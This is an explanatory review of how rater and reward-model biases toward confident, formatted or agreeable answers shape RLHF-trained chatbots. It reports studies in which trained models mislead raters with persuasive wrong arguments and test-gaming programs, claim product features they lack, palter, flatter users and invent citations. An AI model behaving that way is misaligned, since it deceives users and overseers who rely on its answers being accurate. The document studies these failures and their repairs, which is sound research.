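Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They measured each answer as it stood when the user voted, and estimated how its formatting, length and language related to winning, controlling for the model that wrote it. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, compared with 8.3% for length and 16.8% for variety of vocabulary. These effects are small for any one vote. If two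 answers were otherwise evenly matched, the one with one standard deviation more bold text would be expected to win 52.6% of the votes.

Small advantages add up when a model formats nearly every answer the same way. When the researchers adjusted the ranking for all these features, 36 of the 116 models moved at least ten places, and one model that used a lot of formatting fell 48 places. In Chatbot Arena, a larger site of the same kind, Movva and colleagues found that headings, lists and bold text were associated with a 19-point higher win rate.

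Bold text helps a reader find the important part of an answer, and a longer answer may be more complete, so a preference for these features doesn't prove that voters are misled by answers that look authoritative. If style were only a distraction, adjusting for it should have brought the ranking closer to the results of tests of ability, but Zilinskas and colleagues found no such improvement. They recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, which seems right when nobody knows which is the better guide to quality.

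They did not measure hedges or boosters. Their results show that presentation is associated with winning even when people vote on answers to their own questions, but they don't show the same for confident wording. The link between bold text and winning was also considerably weaker when users voted after several turns of conversation. Formatting may matter less to people after a longer conversation, or the users who kept talking may have differed from those who voted earlier.

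### Would raters choose a confident wrong answer over a hedged correct one?

Popular accounts often treat it as an established fact that human raters reward confidence over correctness. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that RLHF produces chatbots that speak as if they know when they do not. According to the essay, raters often prefer a confident answer that is slightly wrong to an accurate one with hedges. The essay cites the 2020 paper that applied RLHF to summaries of online posts, but raters in that project compared summaries, not hedged and confident answers to questions.

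The essay also cites a study in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's replies to patients over physicians' replies. It concludes that the evaluators rewarded presentation instead of facts. But it also notes that the study did not separately assess accuracy, so the chatbot's replies could have been more accurate too. DeVilling may be right about what raters would do, but these sources don't show it.

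Raters who dislike hedging may still choose correct answers, because they also care about accuracy. Which preference has the stronger effect depends on how easily they can spot the mistake. Suppose raters choose a correct answer over a wrong one 80% of the time when neither is hedged, and an unhedged answer over a hedged one 60% of the time when both are correct. Under the Bradley–Terry model, being correct then raises an answer's score by 1.39 points and hedging lowers it by 0.41. If these effects add up, a hedged correct answer scores 0.98 points higher than an unhedged wrong one and wins 73% of the time.

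On a harder question, raters might recognise the correct answer only 55% of the time. Being correct is then worth only 0.20 points, which is less than the penalty for hedging, so the unhedged wrong answer wins 55% of the time. A mild dislike of hedging that does no harm on easy questions can therefore decide which answer wins on hard ones. Results from Hosking and colleagues suggest that the problem may be worse than this calculation implies, because crowdworkers reported fewer errors when the wording was assertive. Confident wording may then earn points for style and also reduce the penalty for being wrong.

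*Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* reports the experiment that comes closest to a direct test. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, then chose between an answer that convincingly agreed with the user and one that explained the mistake. To make the wrong answers persuasive, the researchers generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

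The raters still tended to choose the correct answer, though less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. This fits the calculation above, in which accuracy loses its advantage when raters can't detect it. The result is also encouraging, because few chatbots would produce wrong answers as carefully selected as these. But the correct answers contained explanations and did not have to include hedges, so the experiment tested persuasion more than confidence. Raters might have chosen the correct answers less often if those answers had begun with "I'm not certain, but".

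The researchers gave the same kind of choice to the reward model used in training Claude 2, a chatbot that Anthropic released in 2023. The reward model usually scored a correct answer that explained the mistake above the wrong answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the wrong answer higher 45% of the time. When the correct answer contradicted the user without giving details, the wrong one scored higher 95% of the time. At least for this model, a brief correct answer was at a severe disadvantage against a persuasive wrong one, whether or not the correct answer contained a hedge.

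Research on sycophancy distinguishes agreeing with a user who is right from agreeing with one who is wrong, and research on confidence still needs a similar distinction. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong. They used a language model to grade how much answers in three preference datasets agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other answer did, minus the share in which it agreed less.

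| Comparisons | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All graded comparisons | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| User makes a valid factual claim | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| User makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

The first row shows a mild preference for agreement in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and almost none in Community Alignment. The other rows show that HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena differ greatly despite their similar averages. In HH-RLHF, the preference was much weaker when users made invalid moral claims than when they made valid factual ones, while in Chatbot Arena it was stronger for the invalid moral claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the difference comes partly from who the raters were and what the researchers asked them to do. They also warn that even a dataset in which agreement is mostly deserved could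 teach a model that agreeing is generally rewarded.

The same could be true of confidence, so an overall correlation between assertiveness and winning can't show that raters prefer confidence to truth. To test that, researchers would have to sort the comparisons by whether the confident answer was right.

An experiment could settle the matter more directly. Researchers would take questions with known answers, from easy to very hard, and write a correct and an incorrect reply to each. They would then write each reply in plain, hedged and confidently worded versions, keeping the facts and the amount of detail the same. Raters would judge every pairing, including the confident wrong reply against the hedged correct one. The raters should include both specialists in the subject and non-specialists, because Hosking and colleagues' comparison of crowdworkers with researchers is too small to show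 how much expertise helps.

The raters' instructions should also vary. InstructGPT's raters were told to reward epistemic humility, and the model hedged too much. One group of raters could receive those instructions while another is asked only which reply is better. The difference between their ratings would show how much of the penalty on hedging developers could remove by changing the instructions.

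## How does a bias in ratings pass into a model's behaviour?

Raters' dislike of hedging can pass to a chatbot in two steps. The reward model first learns from raters' choices to score hedged answers lower, and the chatbot then learns to hedge less because that earns more reward. Each step can weaken or strengthen the bias.

### What a reward model learns from biased choices

Suppose raters compare confident and hedged versions of the same answers and pick the confident version 62% of the time. If the preference is equally strong for every pair, the Bradley–Terry fit scores the confident version about 0.5 points higher.

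If raters' bias toward confident answers varies in strength from pair to pair, confident answers can win most comparisons and still score lower on average. Shapira and colleagues prove that the average log-odds determines which kind of answer scores higher on average. The log-odds for a pair is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of raters who pick the confident answer, and it equals the score gap that would explain their choices. Suppose p is 62% for nine pairs in ten and 1% for the tenth, where the confident answer recommends a dangerous dose. Confident answers win 56% of all comparisons. But the score gap is +0.49 for most pairs and −4.6 for the dangerous ones, so confident answers score 0.02 lower on average.

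The proof assumes that some set of scores can reproduce the raters' choices, but Shapira and colleagues give an example with four answers where no set can. The raters' average log-odds favour one kind of answer by 0.32, while the fitted scores favour the other kind by 0.07. Fitting a single score to inconsistent choices can therefore reverse a bias rather than pass it on.

### Do reward models favour confident answers?

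In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) changed only the confidence score attached to each answer. They used RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of each answer. High scores ranged from 7 to 10 and low scores from 0 to 3, and an instruction in the prompt explained the scale. They tested a conventional reward model and a chatbot trained directly on preference pairs. The probabilities that such a chatbot assigns to answers can serve as rewards.

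Both models consistently scored an answer higher when it came with high confidence, even if it was the worse of the pair. When the researchers attached low confidence to the better answers and high confidence to the worse ones, the models preferred the worse answers much more often than before.

Raters probably did not teach the models this preference directly, because preference datasets rarely contain numerical confidence scores. The models may have generalised from raters' dislike of phrases such as "I'm not sure", or learned the association from the text used to teach them language. A bias in a reward model therefore does not prove that its raters had the same bias.

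Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how five reward models, four of them close to the state of the art, respond to verbal hedges in *One Bias After Another*. They compared "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". They think a reward model that can do the task should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a plain wrong one. But all five models preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over the wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

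This test compares a hedged correct answer with an unhedged wrong one, which the studies of human raters did not do. It is also better evidence than the earlier reward-model test about capital cities, because it used complete answers instead of unfinished replies.

The answers were very short, however, so the hedge made up much of the text. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, introduced JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark that uses ordinary chatbot answers. They started from pairs of answers that people had already compared. For most of the biases, a language model rewrote the worse answer to add a feature, such as assertive wording, and rewrote the better answer to remove it. A second language model checked the pairs, and the researchers kept only those in which its choice still matched the original human choice. The table shows how often the rewriting made seven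 reward models reverse a correct judgement.

| Feature of the worse answer | Correct judgements reversed |
|---|---|
| Citations or authoritative references | 3.5% to 12.4% |
| Assertive wording | 6.3% to 28.1% |
| Agreement with the user | 10.5% to 20.5% |
| Greater length | 12.5% to 38.2% |
| Attractive formatting | 20.4% to 50.2% |

Assertive wording misled every model some of the time, but attractive formatting misled them more often. The lowest rates may be mostly noise, because rewriting an answer can change its score for reasons unrelated to the feature being tested. Across all the biases tested, the reward model least often misled by assertiveness changed 288 correct judgements to wrong ones and 243 wrong judgements to correct ones. The model most often misled by it changed 552 correct judgements to wrong ones and 220 wrong judgements to correct ones, which is much clearer evidence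 of bias.

Three of the reward models appear in both studies, and two of them reversed only 6% to 7% of their correct judgements on JudgeBiasBench. A hedge may matter less in a long answer, where the reward model has more content to judge. The researchers may also have removed some of the most misleading pairs by discarding those that the second language model misjudged.

Replacing reward models with language models prompted to act as judges does not remove the problem. On JudgeBiasBench, assertive wording reversed 5.9% of correct judgements by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 35.3% by GPT-3.5 Turbo. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) similarly tests such judges with wrong answers containing phrases like "It is definitively established that" and correct ones containing phrases like "It is possible that". The paper also tests them separately with wrong answers that cite invented studies.

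### Do reward models exaggerate raters' biases?

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared the choices of four reward models with those of people on the same pairs of answers. They used a language model to add one of five features to an answer: length, list formatting, jargon, excessive agreement with the user, or vagueness. The language model then rewrote the result to remove the feature, so that both answers in a pair had been rewritten. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority choice counted as the human preference.

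The reward models favoured jargon and vagueness far more than people did, and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of those pairs. For list formatting, they disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. They chose agreeable answers about as often as people did, but often on different questions, so they disagreed with the majority on about 40% of pairs. Language models acting as judges chose the agreeable answer 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

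The study did not test assertiveness, but jargon is the closest of the five features it did test, since jargon can make an answer sound expert without making it more useful. In a sample of the reward models' training data, raters chose the answer with jargon in 54.4% of the pairs where only one answer contained it.

Comparing how often people and reward models choose an answer can make a reward model look more biased than it is. If raters choose the answer with more jargon 54.4% of the time, the corresponding score gap is only 0.18. When two answers differ only in jargon, a reward model that has learned this gap exactly will score the one with more jargon higher every time, even though it predicts that 45.6% of raters would choose the other.

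This does not explain all of the disagreement, because people and reward models also leaned in opposite directions. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people notice a feature more when it is isolated, whereas in training data it is mixed with other differences. For example, raters may have preferred an answer with technical terms because it was more accurate, and the reward model may have learned to reward the terms themselves.

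### How training amplifies a small advantage

The second step is training the chatbot against the reward model. Shapira and colleagues work out exactly how this changes the frequency of any feature of the chatbot's answers. Let g be 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Because the best policy weights the base model's answers by e^(βr), the new average of g is E[g × e^(βr)] / E[e^(βr)], where both averages are over the base model's answers. Subtracting the old average, E[g], gives the theorem:

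change in the average of g = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)]

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. The denominator is always positive, so a feature becomes more common exactly when the base model's answers with that feature tend to have a high exponentiated reward, e^(βr).

Shapira and colleagues apply the theorem to sycophancy and test only that in their experiments. But the proof holds for any bounded measurement of an answer, such as its length, whether it is confidently worded, or whether it contains a joke.

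Suppose a base model words 40% of its wrong answers confidently, and confident wording earns 0.5 more reward because raters pick it 62% of the time. If the wrong answers otherwise score the same, then after training the share of them that are confident is:

0.4e^(0.5β) / (0.4e^(0.5β) + 0.6)

| Optimisation pressure β | Share of wrong answers worded confidently |
|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 40% |
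| 1 | 52% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 4 | 83% |
| 6 | 93% |

The raters' preference is the same in every row, but each extra unit of β multiplies the odds of confident wording by about 1.65.

The value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, because doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β. The formula also describes a policy that has fully optimised its objective, but real training only approximates this, so its results may differ.

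The table shows how the chatbot words its mistakes, but training may also change how many mistakes it makes. Suppose the base model is right half the time and words 40% of both its right and wrong answers confidently, so that 20% of all its answers are confident and wrong. If correct answers earn a bonus as well as confident ones, and the two bonuses add up, that share after training depends on how easily raters recognise a correct answer.

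| How often raters pick the correct answer | Confident and wrong at β = 2 | Confident and wrong at β = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4% of all answers | Under 0.1% |
| 55% | 26% | 21% |
| 50% | 32% | 47% |

Confident mistakes almost disappear when raters can usually recognise the correct answer, although nearly all the mistakes that remain are confident. If raters can only guess, confident mistakes more than double. In the middle row, they rise and then fall because the share of confident wording levels off near 100% while the small advantage of being correct continues to accumulate.

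### When a feature does not spread

A behaviour can become more common even if it earns less reward on average, because e^(βr) gives extra weight to the highest scores. Suppose 40% of a base model's answers to a question are confident and wrong, and the other 60% are correct. Every correct answer scores 1. Of the confident wrong answers, 99% score 0 and 1% are persuasive enough to score 3.

The confident wrong answers have an average reward of only 0.03, and weak training reduces their share from 40% to 23% when β is 1. Stronger training raises it again, to 31% when β is 2 and 73% when β is 3, because the policy increasingly repeats the few persuasive wrong answers. Shapira and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a bad behaviour becomes more common under weak training and less common under strong training.

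Developers therefore can't rule out an increase in confident wrong answers by checking that correct answers score higher on average. Correct answers also have to score higher throughout the upper tail, the range of unusually high scores. If correct answers are at least as likely as confident wrong ones to exceed any given score, confident wrong answers cannot become more common at any β.

Training also has little effect if the base model's behaviour hardly varies. When g is either 0 or 1, the change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the base model's rate for the behaviour. Training therefore can't make confident wrong answers more common if the base model words all of its wrong answers confidently, or none of them. A low rate offers less protection as the pressure β increases. If the base model words only 1% of its wrong answers confidently, the 0.5 bonus raises the share to about 3%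 when β is 2, but to 17% when β is 6.

### Choosing the best of several answers

Developers can also use a reward model without training the chatbot on it. In best-of-N selection, the chatbot writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar theorem for this method:

change in the average of g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

U is an answer's rank, measured as the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than it does. A feature becomes more common if answers that have it rank near the top. Suppose 40% of wrong answers are worded confidently and the wrong answers differ in no other way. Even a tiny bonus for confidence then ranks all the confident ones above the rest. The higher-scoring of two randomly drawn wrong answers will be confident 64% of the time, and the highest-scoring of five will be confident 92%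 of the time. In practice, answers differ in many ways, and such a bonus would often be too small to change which one ranks first.

Shapira and colleagues tested their prediction for sycophancy on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the replies that agreed with the mistake had the higher average score.

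They then applied best-of-N selection to fresh answers. As N grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less so on the others. This supports the claim that the reward model determines whether sycophancy rises or falls. The same experiment would work for assertiveness, with confident and hedged wrong answers in place of agreeing and correcting ones.

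### Adding a penalty to the reward

If a reward model pays too much for a behaviour, the obvious repair is to subtract the excess. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops a behaviour from becoming more common than it was in the base model:

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if that is negative

Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the base model's answers that show the behaviour, and m₀ is the average over those that don't. If confident wording always adds 0.5 to the reward, then m₁/m₀ is e^(0.5β) and the penalty is 0.5 at every β. Subtracting this penalty returns the share of confident wrong answers to 40%. The example with a few persuasive answers needs no penalty when β is 1 or 2, but needs one of about 0.47 when β is 3.

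Of all the policies that keep the behaviour from growing, this penalty produces the one closest, in KL divergence, to the policy that ordinary RLHF would have produced. It does not change the relative probabilities of any two confident answers, or of any two hedged answers. Because the ideal penalty differs from prompt to prompt, Shapira and colleagues also propose a single penalty that keeps the behaviour from growing on average. They did not test either version in training, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

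The penalty requires a detector for the behaviour during training, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Detecting confident wording is fairly easy, but penalising it everywhere would also make correct answers less confident. To penalise only confident mistakes, developers would have to know which answers are wrong, and then they could reward correctness directly. The penalty also preserves any overconfidence the base model had.

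### Teaching the reward about confidence

Leng and colleagues propose two fixes that don't require a set of correct answers. Both modify proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm typically used in RLHF.

The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on copies of the preference data in which each answer appears once with a high confidence score and once with a low one. For each pair it minimises this penalty, where R is the reward:

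−log σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

The first term trains the reward model to score high confidence above low confidence on answers that raters chose, and the second trains it to do the reverse on answers they rejected.

The second repair, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. It removes the confidence statement from an answer, scores what is left, and compares that score, r̂, with a running average of recent scores, Δ:

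r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5)

Here s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the running average score is 1, an answer that scores 1.5 gets a reward of 1.9 when s is 0.9 and 1.1 when s is 0.1. An answer that scores 0.5 gets 0.1 when s is 0.9 and 0.9 when s is 0.1. High confidence therefore raises the reward only for answers that score above average.

Leng and colleagues tested both methods on two models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, and six datasets. The table shows the results for Llama3-8B when it answered multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge without first writing out its reasoning. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. The last column shows the chance that the model stated higher confidence in a correct answer than in a wrong one, with ties counted as half, so 50% means that its confidence was no better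 than chance at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

| Training | Calibration error | Accuracy | Correct answer more confident than wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 20.8 | 71.8% | 59% |
| Ordinary PPO | 17.3 | 76.4% | 58% |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 22.2 | 77.5% | 51% |
| PPO-M | 12.1 | 77.1% | 56% |
| PPO-C | 4.6 | 77.0% | 58% |

The third and fourth rows give the most direct evidence that a reward model's bias passes to the chatbot. Both runs included prompts that asked for a confidence score, but they used different reward models. With the ordinary reward model, stated confidence became almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Calibration error was 10 points lower with the retrained reward model, and accuracy was almost the same.

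The repairs worked mainly by lowering confidence overall. PPO-C cut calibration error to 4.6 points, but the model's confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones no better than it did after ordinary PPO. A user would see less overstated confidence but would learn little more about which answers to doubt.

Both methods also assume that the preference data is correct. If raters chose a confident wrong answer, PPO-M trains the reward model to score that answer higher when it comes with high confidence. PPO-C also rewards high confidence in that answer if the reward model scores it above average. The PPO-C formula is linear in the stated confidence s, so the confidence that earns the highest reward for any given answer is always 0 or 1. A chatbot that is 70% sure would therefore get a higher reward by exaggerating.

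Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO makes calibration worse than it was before RLHF, but their figures are mixed. For Llama3-8B, calibration error fell in nine of 12 comparisons. For Mistral-7B answering directly, the error rose on five of the six datasets, by less than two points each time.

A model's calibration error can fall without the model becoming less confident, if it gets more answers right. When Llama3-8B wrote out its reasoning on school maths problems, ordinary PPO reduced its calibration error from 43.7 points to 25.7. If a model always gave its confidence as 100%, its calibration error would equal its rate of wrong answers. Llama3-8B's rate of wrong answers was close to its calibration error both before training (45.2%) and after (26.1%), so it seems to have given nearly 100% confidence both times and improved only because it got more problems right.

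### Editing the reward model, and overcorrecting it

Two other repairs change how a trained reward model uses what it has learned. Fein and colleagues gave a reward model hedged and plain versions of the same answers and compared its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction that corresponds to hedging. They then removed the component along that direction from each answer's activations before the model computed a score.

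The edited models preferred plain wording on questions where they had originally ranked the correct answer first, and hedged wording where they had ranked a wrong answer first. This suggests that the reward models already contained some information about when to hedge, and that a general penalty on hedging had masked it. Average accuracy on a broad benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

A similar edit for stated confidence worked less consistently. At full strength, it raised the correlation between an answer's correctness and the confidence level the reward model favoured from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. The second model had probably been using stated confidence sensibly, so the edit removed useful information along with the bias.

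*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits only the last step of a reward model, where the model combines its activations into a score. It learns a separate correction for each of several features, including confidence and hedging. For each new dataset, it applies the corrections for the features that most affect the scores. On JudgeBiasBench, it raised the average accuracy of five reward models from 67.0% to 73.9%.

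They also trained chatbots with the original and edited versions of one reward model, and had another language model grade the results. One small chatbot's sycophancy score rose from 0.06 to 0.11 after training with the original version and fell to 0.03 with the edited one, while the quality of its answers was almost identical. These experiments measured only wordiness and sycophancy, so they do not show whether editing the reward model also makes a chatbot less assertive.

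Any of these repairs can overcorrect. Fein and colleagues found that several recent reward models, whose developers had tried to stop them from favouring long answers, preferred short wrong answers to long correct ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on examples in which the answer with the unwanted feature was always the rejected one. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, because the models had already favoured sycophantic answers slightly less than people did.

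JudgeBiasBench can hide this kind of overcorrection. Zhou, Huang and colleagues trained reward models on flawed answers that displayed the unwanted features. For one model, the features reversed 9.3% of correct judgements, compared with 31.2% after ordinary training. But its accuracy was 77.2% on the original pairs and 83.7% on the rewritten ones. A model that ignored the features should have scored about the same on both, so this one may have learned to treat them as signs of a bad answer.

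In the benchmark's assertiveness test, the confident answer is always the worse one, so a reward model that scored confident wording lower would do well. Putting the confident wording on the better answer in half of the pairs would distinguish such a model from one that scores answers on their quality.

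## Do trained models become more convincing without becoming more correct?

Training makes a chatbot more convincing without making it more correct if people accept more of its answers than before, but the share that are right doesn't rise. Testing this requires questions with known answers and people to judge the replies. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Three other researchers later re-examined the code and found that the models had often lacked the information they needed to answer correctly.

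### Persuasive mistakes

Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program. The researchers could tell which replies were correct because several readers without a time limit had determined the answers to the story questions, and the programming problems had an average of 34 tests each.

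The researchers trained the story model with two different rewards. One came from a reward model fitted to people's judgements of arguments about the stories, and the other from a reward model fitted to votes in Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model for those. Raters in a pilot study had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed its two easiest tests.

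Thirty-five experienced readers and ten computer science or electronics students then judged replies from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the story, but the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments), far too long to read in that time. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

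| Task and reward | Change in replies accepted | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong replies that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions it failed. In the first row, raters gave the wrong verdict more than half the time after training.

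Raters' explanations suggest that the content of the replies misled them. Before training, the story model often contradicted itself when it argued for a wrong answer. After training, it argued more consistently and invented more relevant evidence. The programs became harder to read and better at passing the raters' own tests. One wrong program passed all four tests a rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. Wen and colleagues did not count hedges or boosters, so their results apply to persuasiveness in general, not to confident wording specifically.

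They also trained models with a reward for correctness itself and had people judge the replies to 160 of the questions. This time correctness rose, and the share of wrong replies that raters accepted grew much less than before. This comparison is the paper's best evidence that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the mistakes more persuasive.

### What the models could not see

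Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, report that the training code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. During training, the reward models received none of the story and scored each argument from only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself.

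A model in this position can rarely learn to answer correctly, and the reward model can't detect whether its answers are correct. The task also didn't allow "I don't know" as an answer, but the model could still earn more reward by arguing better. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model chose the same letter for about 98% of the questions, regardless of the story.

They then ran a corrected version with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

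To isolate the effect of the missing text, they removed it again but kept the new model and the reasoning. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, which shows how much the full story had helped. But accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text alone doesn't explain the small decline in the original experiment, although they say it does in the summary of their post. The older model or its prompt probably contributed. The arguments could still have become more persuasive as the reward rose, but nobody asked people to judge them.

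Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the other two settings or repeat any of the human judgements. They argue that the other reward for stories has the same flaw, because its reward model wasn't given the story either. In the programming setting, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each solution to 384 tokens. This limit may have encouraged the dense, unreadable programs that raters found hard to check.

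Wen and colleagues replied that these restrictions were part of the design, because real raters can't check a long article in a few minutes either. They added that common training software also truncates text, and they stand by their claim that the deception was unintended. A table in their paper's appendix does leave the story out of the reward model's inputs. But it also leaves the story out of the policy's inputs, although the policy received part of it, so readers could easily have missed the restriction.

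The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the policy. A reward model without the story resembles a rater who has no time to read it, but a developer who wanted correct answers would not knowingly hide the story from the model that answers. The human judgements are still good evidence that people accepted more of these particular models' mistakes after training, but weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has the same effect.

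Chandna and colleagues accept the general worry. They write that optimising for human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has already happened in products trained on feedback from users rather than paid annotators.

### Claims that a shopper cannot check

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that had relevant information its users lacked. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speaking without caring whether what one says is true. In the simulated shop, a user asks for a product with a certain feature, such as 8K resolution. The assistant has a table of product features, but the user can see only the prices.

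The researchers compared Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. They varied the table's information about the cheapest product and had a language model classify the assistant's claims.

| What the table said | Assistant claimed the feature before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
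| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In the clearest example of a model becoming more pleasing and less correct, the assistant's claims matched its information 71% of the time before training and 44% afterwards, averaged over the three cases. But more than 80% of the trained model's replies earned the top satisfaction rating, which Liang and colleagues describe as a 48% increase.

Training might have confused the model about the facts or only changed what it told users. To find out which, the researchers asked it about the facts in multiple-choice form and treated the probability it gave to a statement as its belief. They found that the beliefs survived training better than the claims did. They summarise the gap with a "Bullshit Index":

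BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

Here p is the model's belief that a statement is true, y is 1 if the model claims the statement is true and 0 if it claims the statement is false, and r is the correlation between p and y. An index near 0 means the model's claims closely follow its beliefs, and an index near 1 means they are almost unrelated. The index rose by about 0.29 after RLHF.

However, the index can rise even if a model's claims still depend entirely on its beliefs. Suppose the beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A model that claims every feature it considers more than 50% likely has an index of 0.13. If it instead claims every feature it considers at least 10% likely, its index is 0.48. The trained assistant may therefore have started claiming features it considers less likely, rather than making claims regardless of its beliefs. It still claimed the feature less often when the table showed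 that the product lacked it.

After training, the assistant made 55.6% more unverified claims and did 57.8% more paltering, which means saying true things in order to mislead. It also became vaguer, using 26.8% more "weasel words", such as "may help in some cases". So RLHF can increase both bold claims and vague qualifiers if both please the person giving feedback. These figures are rough, because a language model did the labelling and people who labelled a sample agreed with one another only slightly more than chance. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, the increases were much smaller, at about 8% to 10%.

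The trained models came from *RLHS* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. Satisfaction ratings rose throughout training while the real value of the assistant's help fell, eventually below zero. When the researchers instead collected feedback after simulating how the purchase turned out, the value of the help improved substantially, and the assistant admitted when a product lacked the feature.

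### Invented citations

A made-up reference can make a chatbot's answer look authoritative, and checking it takes time. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) examined when models start to invent references by putting 900 questions about law, science and medicine to 12 versions of open models. A third of the questions were about well-known works, a third were about real but obscure ones, and a third had no correct citation. Naboulsi registered the predictions and the analysis before collecting answers.

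For the obscure works, the estimated share of answers with at least one invented citation rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the fully trained ones. The base models' lower rate does not show that they were more careful, because they cited far less often. Across the full set of questions, they gave citations in 5% to 21% of their answers, compared with 76% to 84% for the fully trained models.

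Training on preferences may have made models more likely to invent citations, but most of the rise came before it. The first stage of post-training is usually supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers. This stage multiplied the odds of an invented citation by about 10. The next stage trained the models directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, after which the odds were 17 times those of the base models. The odds stayed at that level after the final stage.

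Asking the trained models for at least two citations raised the share of answers with an invented citation from 34% to 74%. Asking only for a longer answer raised it to 45%, so length explains just part of the increase. In the three original base models, the citation request lowered the share from 9% to under 1%. In a fourth base model, which Naboulsi added later, the share rose from 48% to 72%, similar to the trained models.

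Naboulsi also tested whether a careless evaluator would reward this behaviour. A simple preference model that used only surface features of citations preferred a trained model's answer to its base model's answer 86% of the time. The figure fell to 52% when both answers had the same number of citations, so the preference model was rewarding the number of citations rather than how scholarly they looked.

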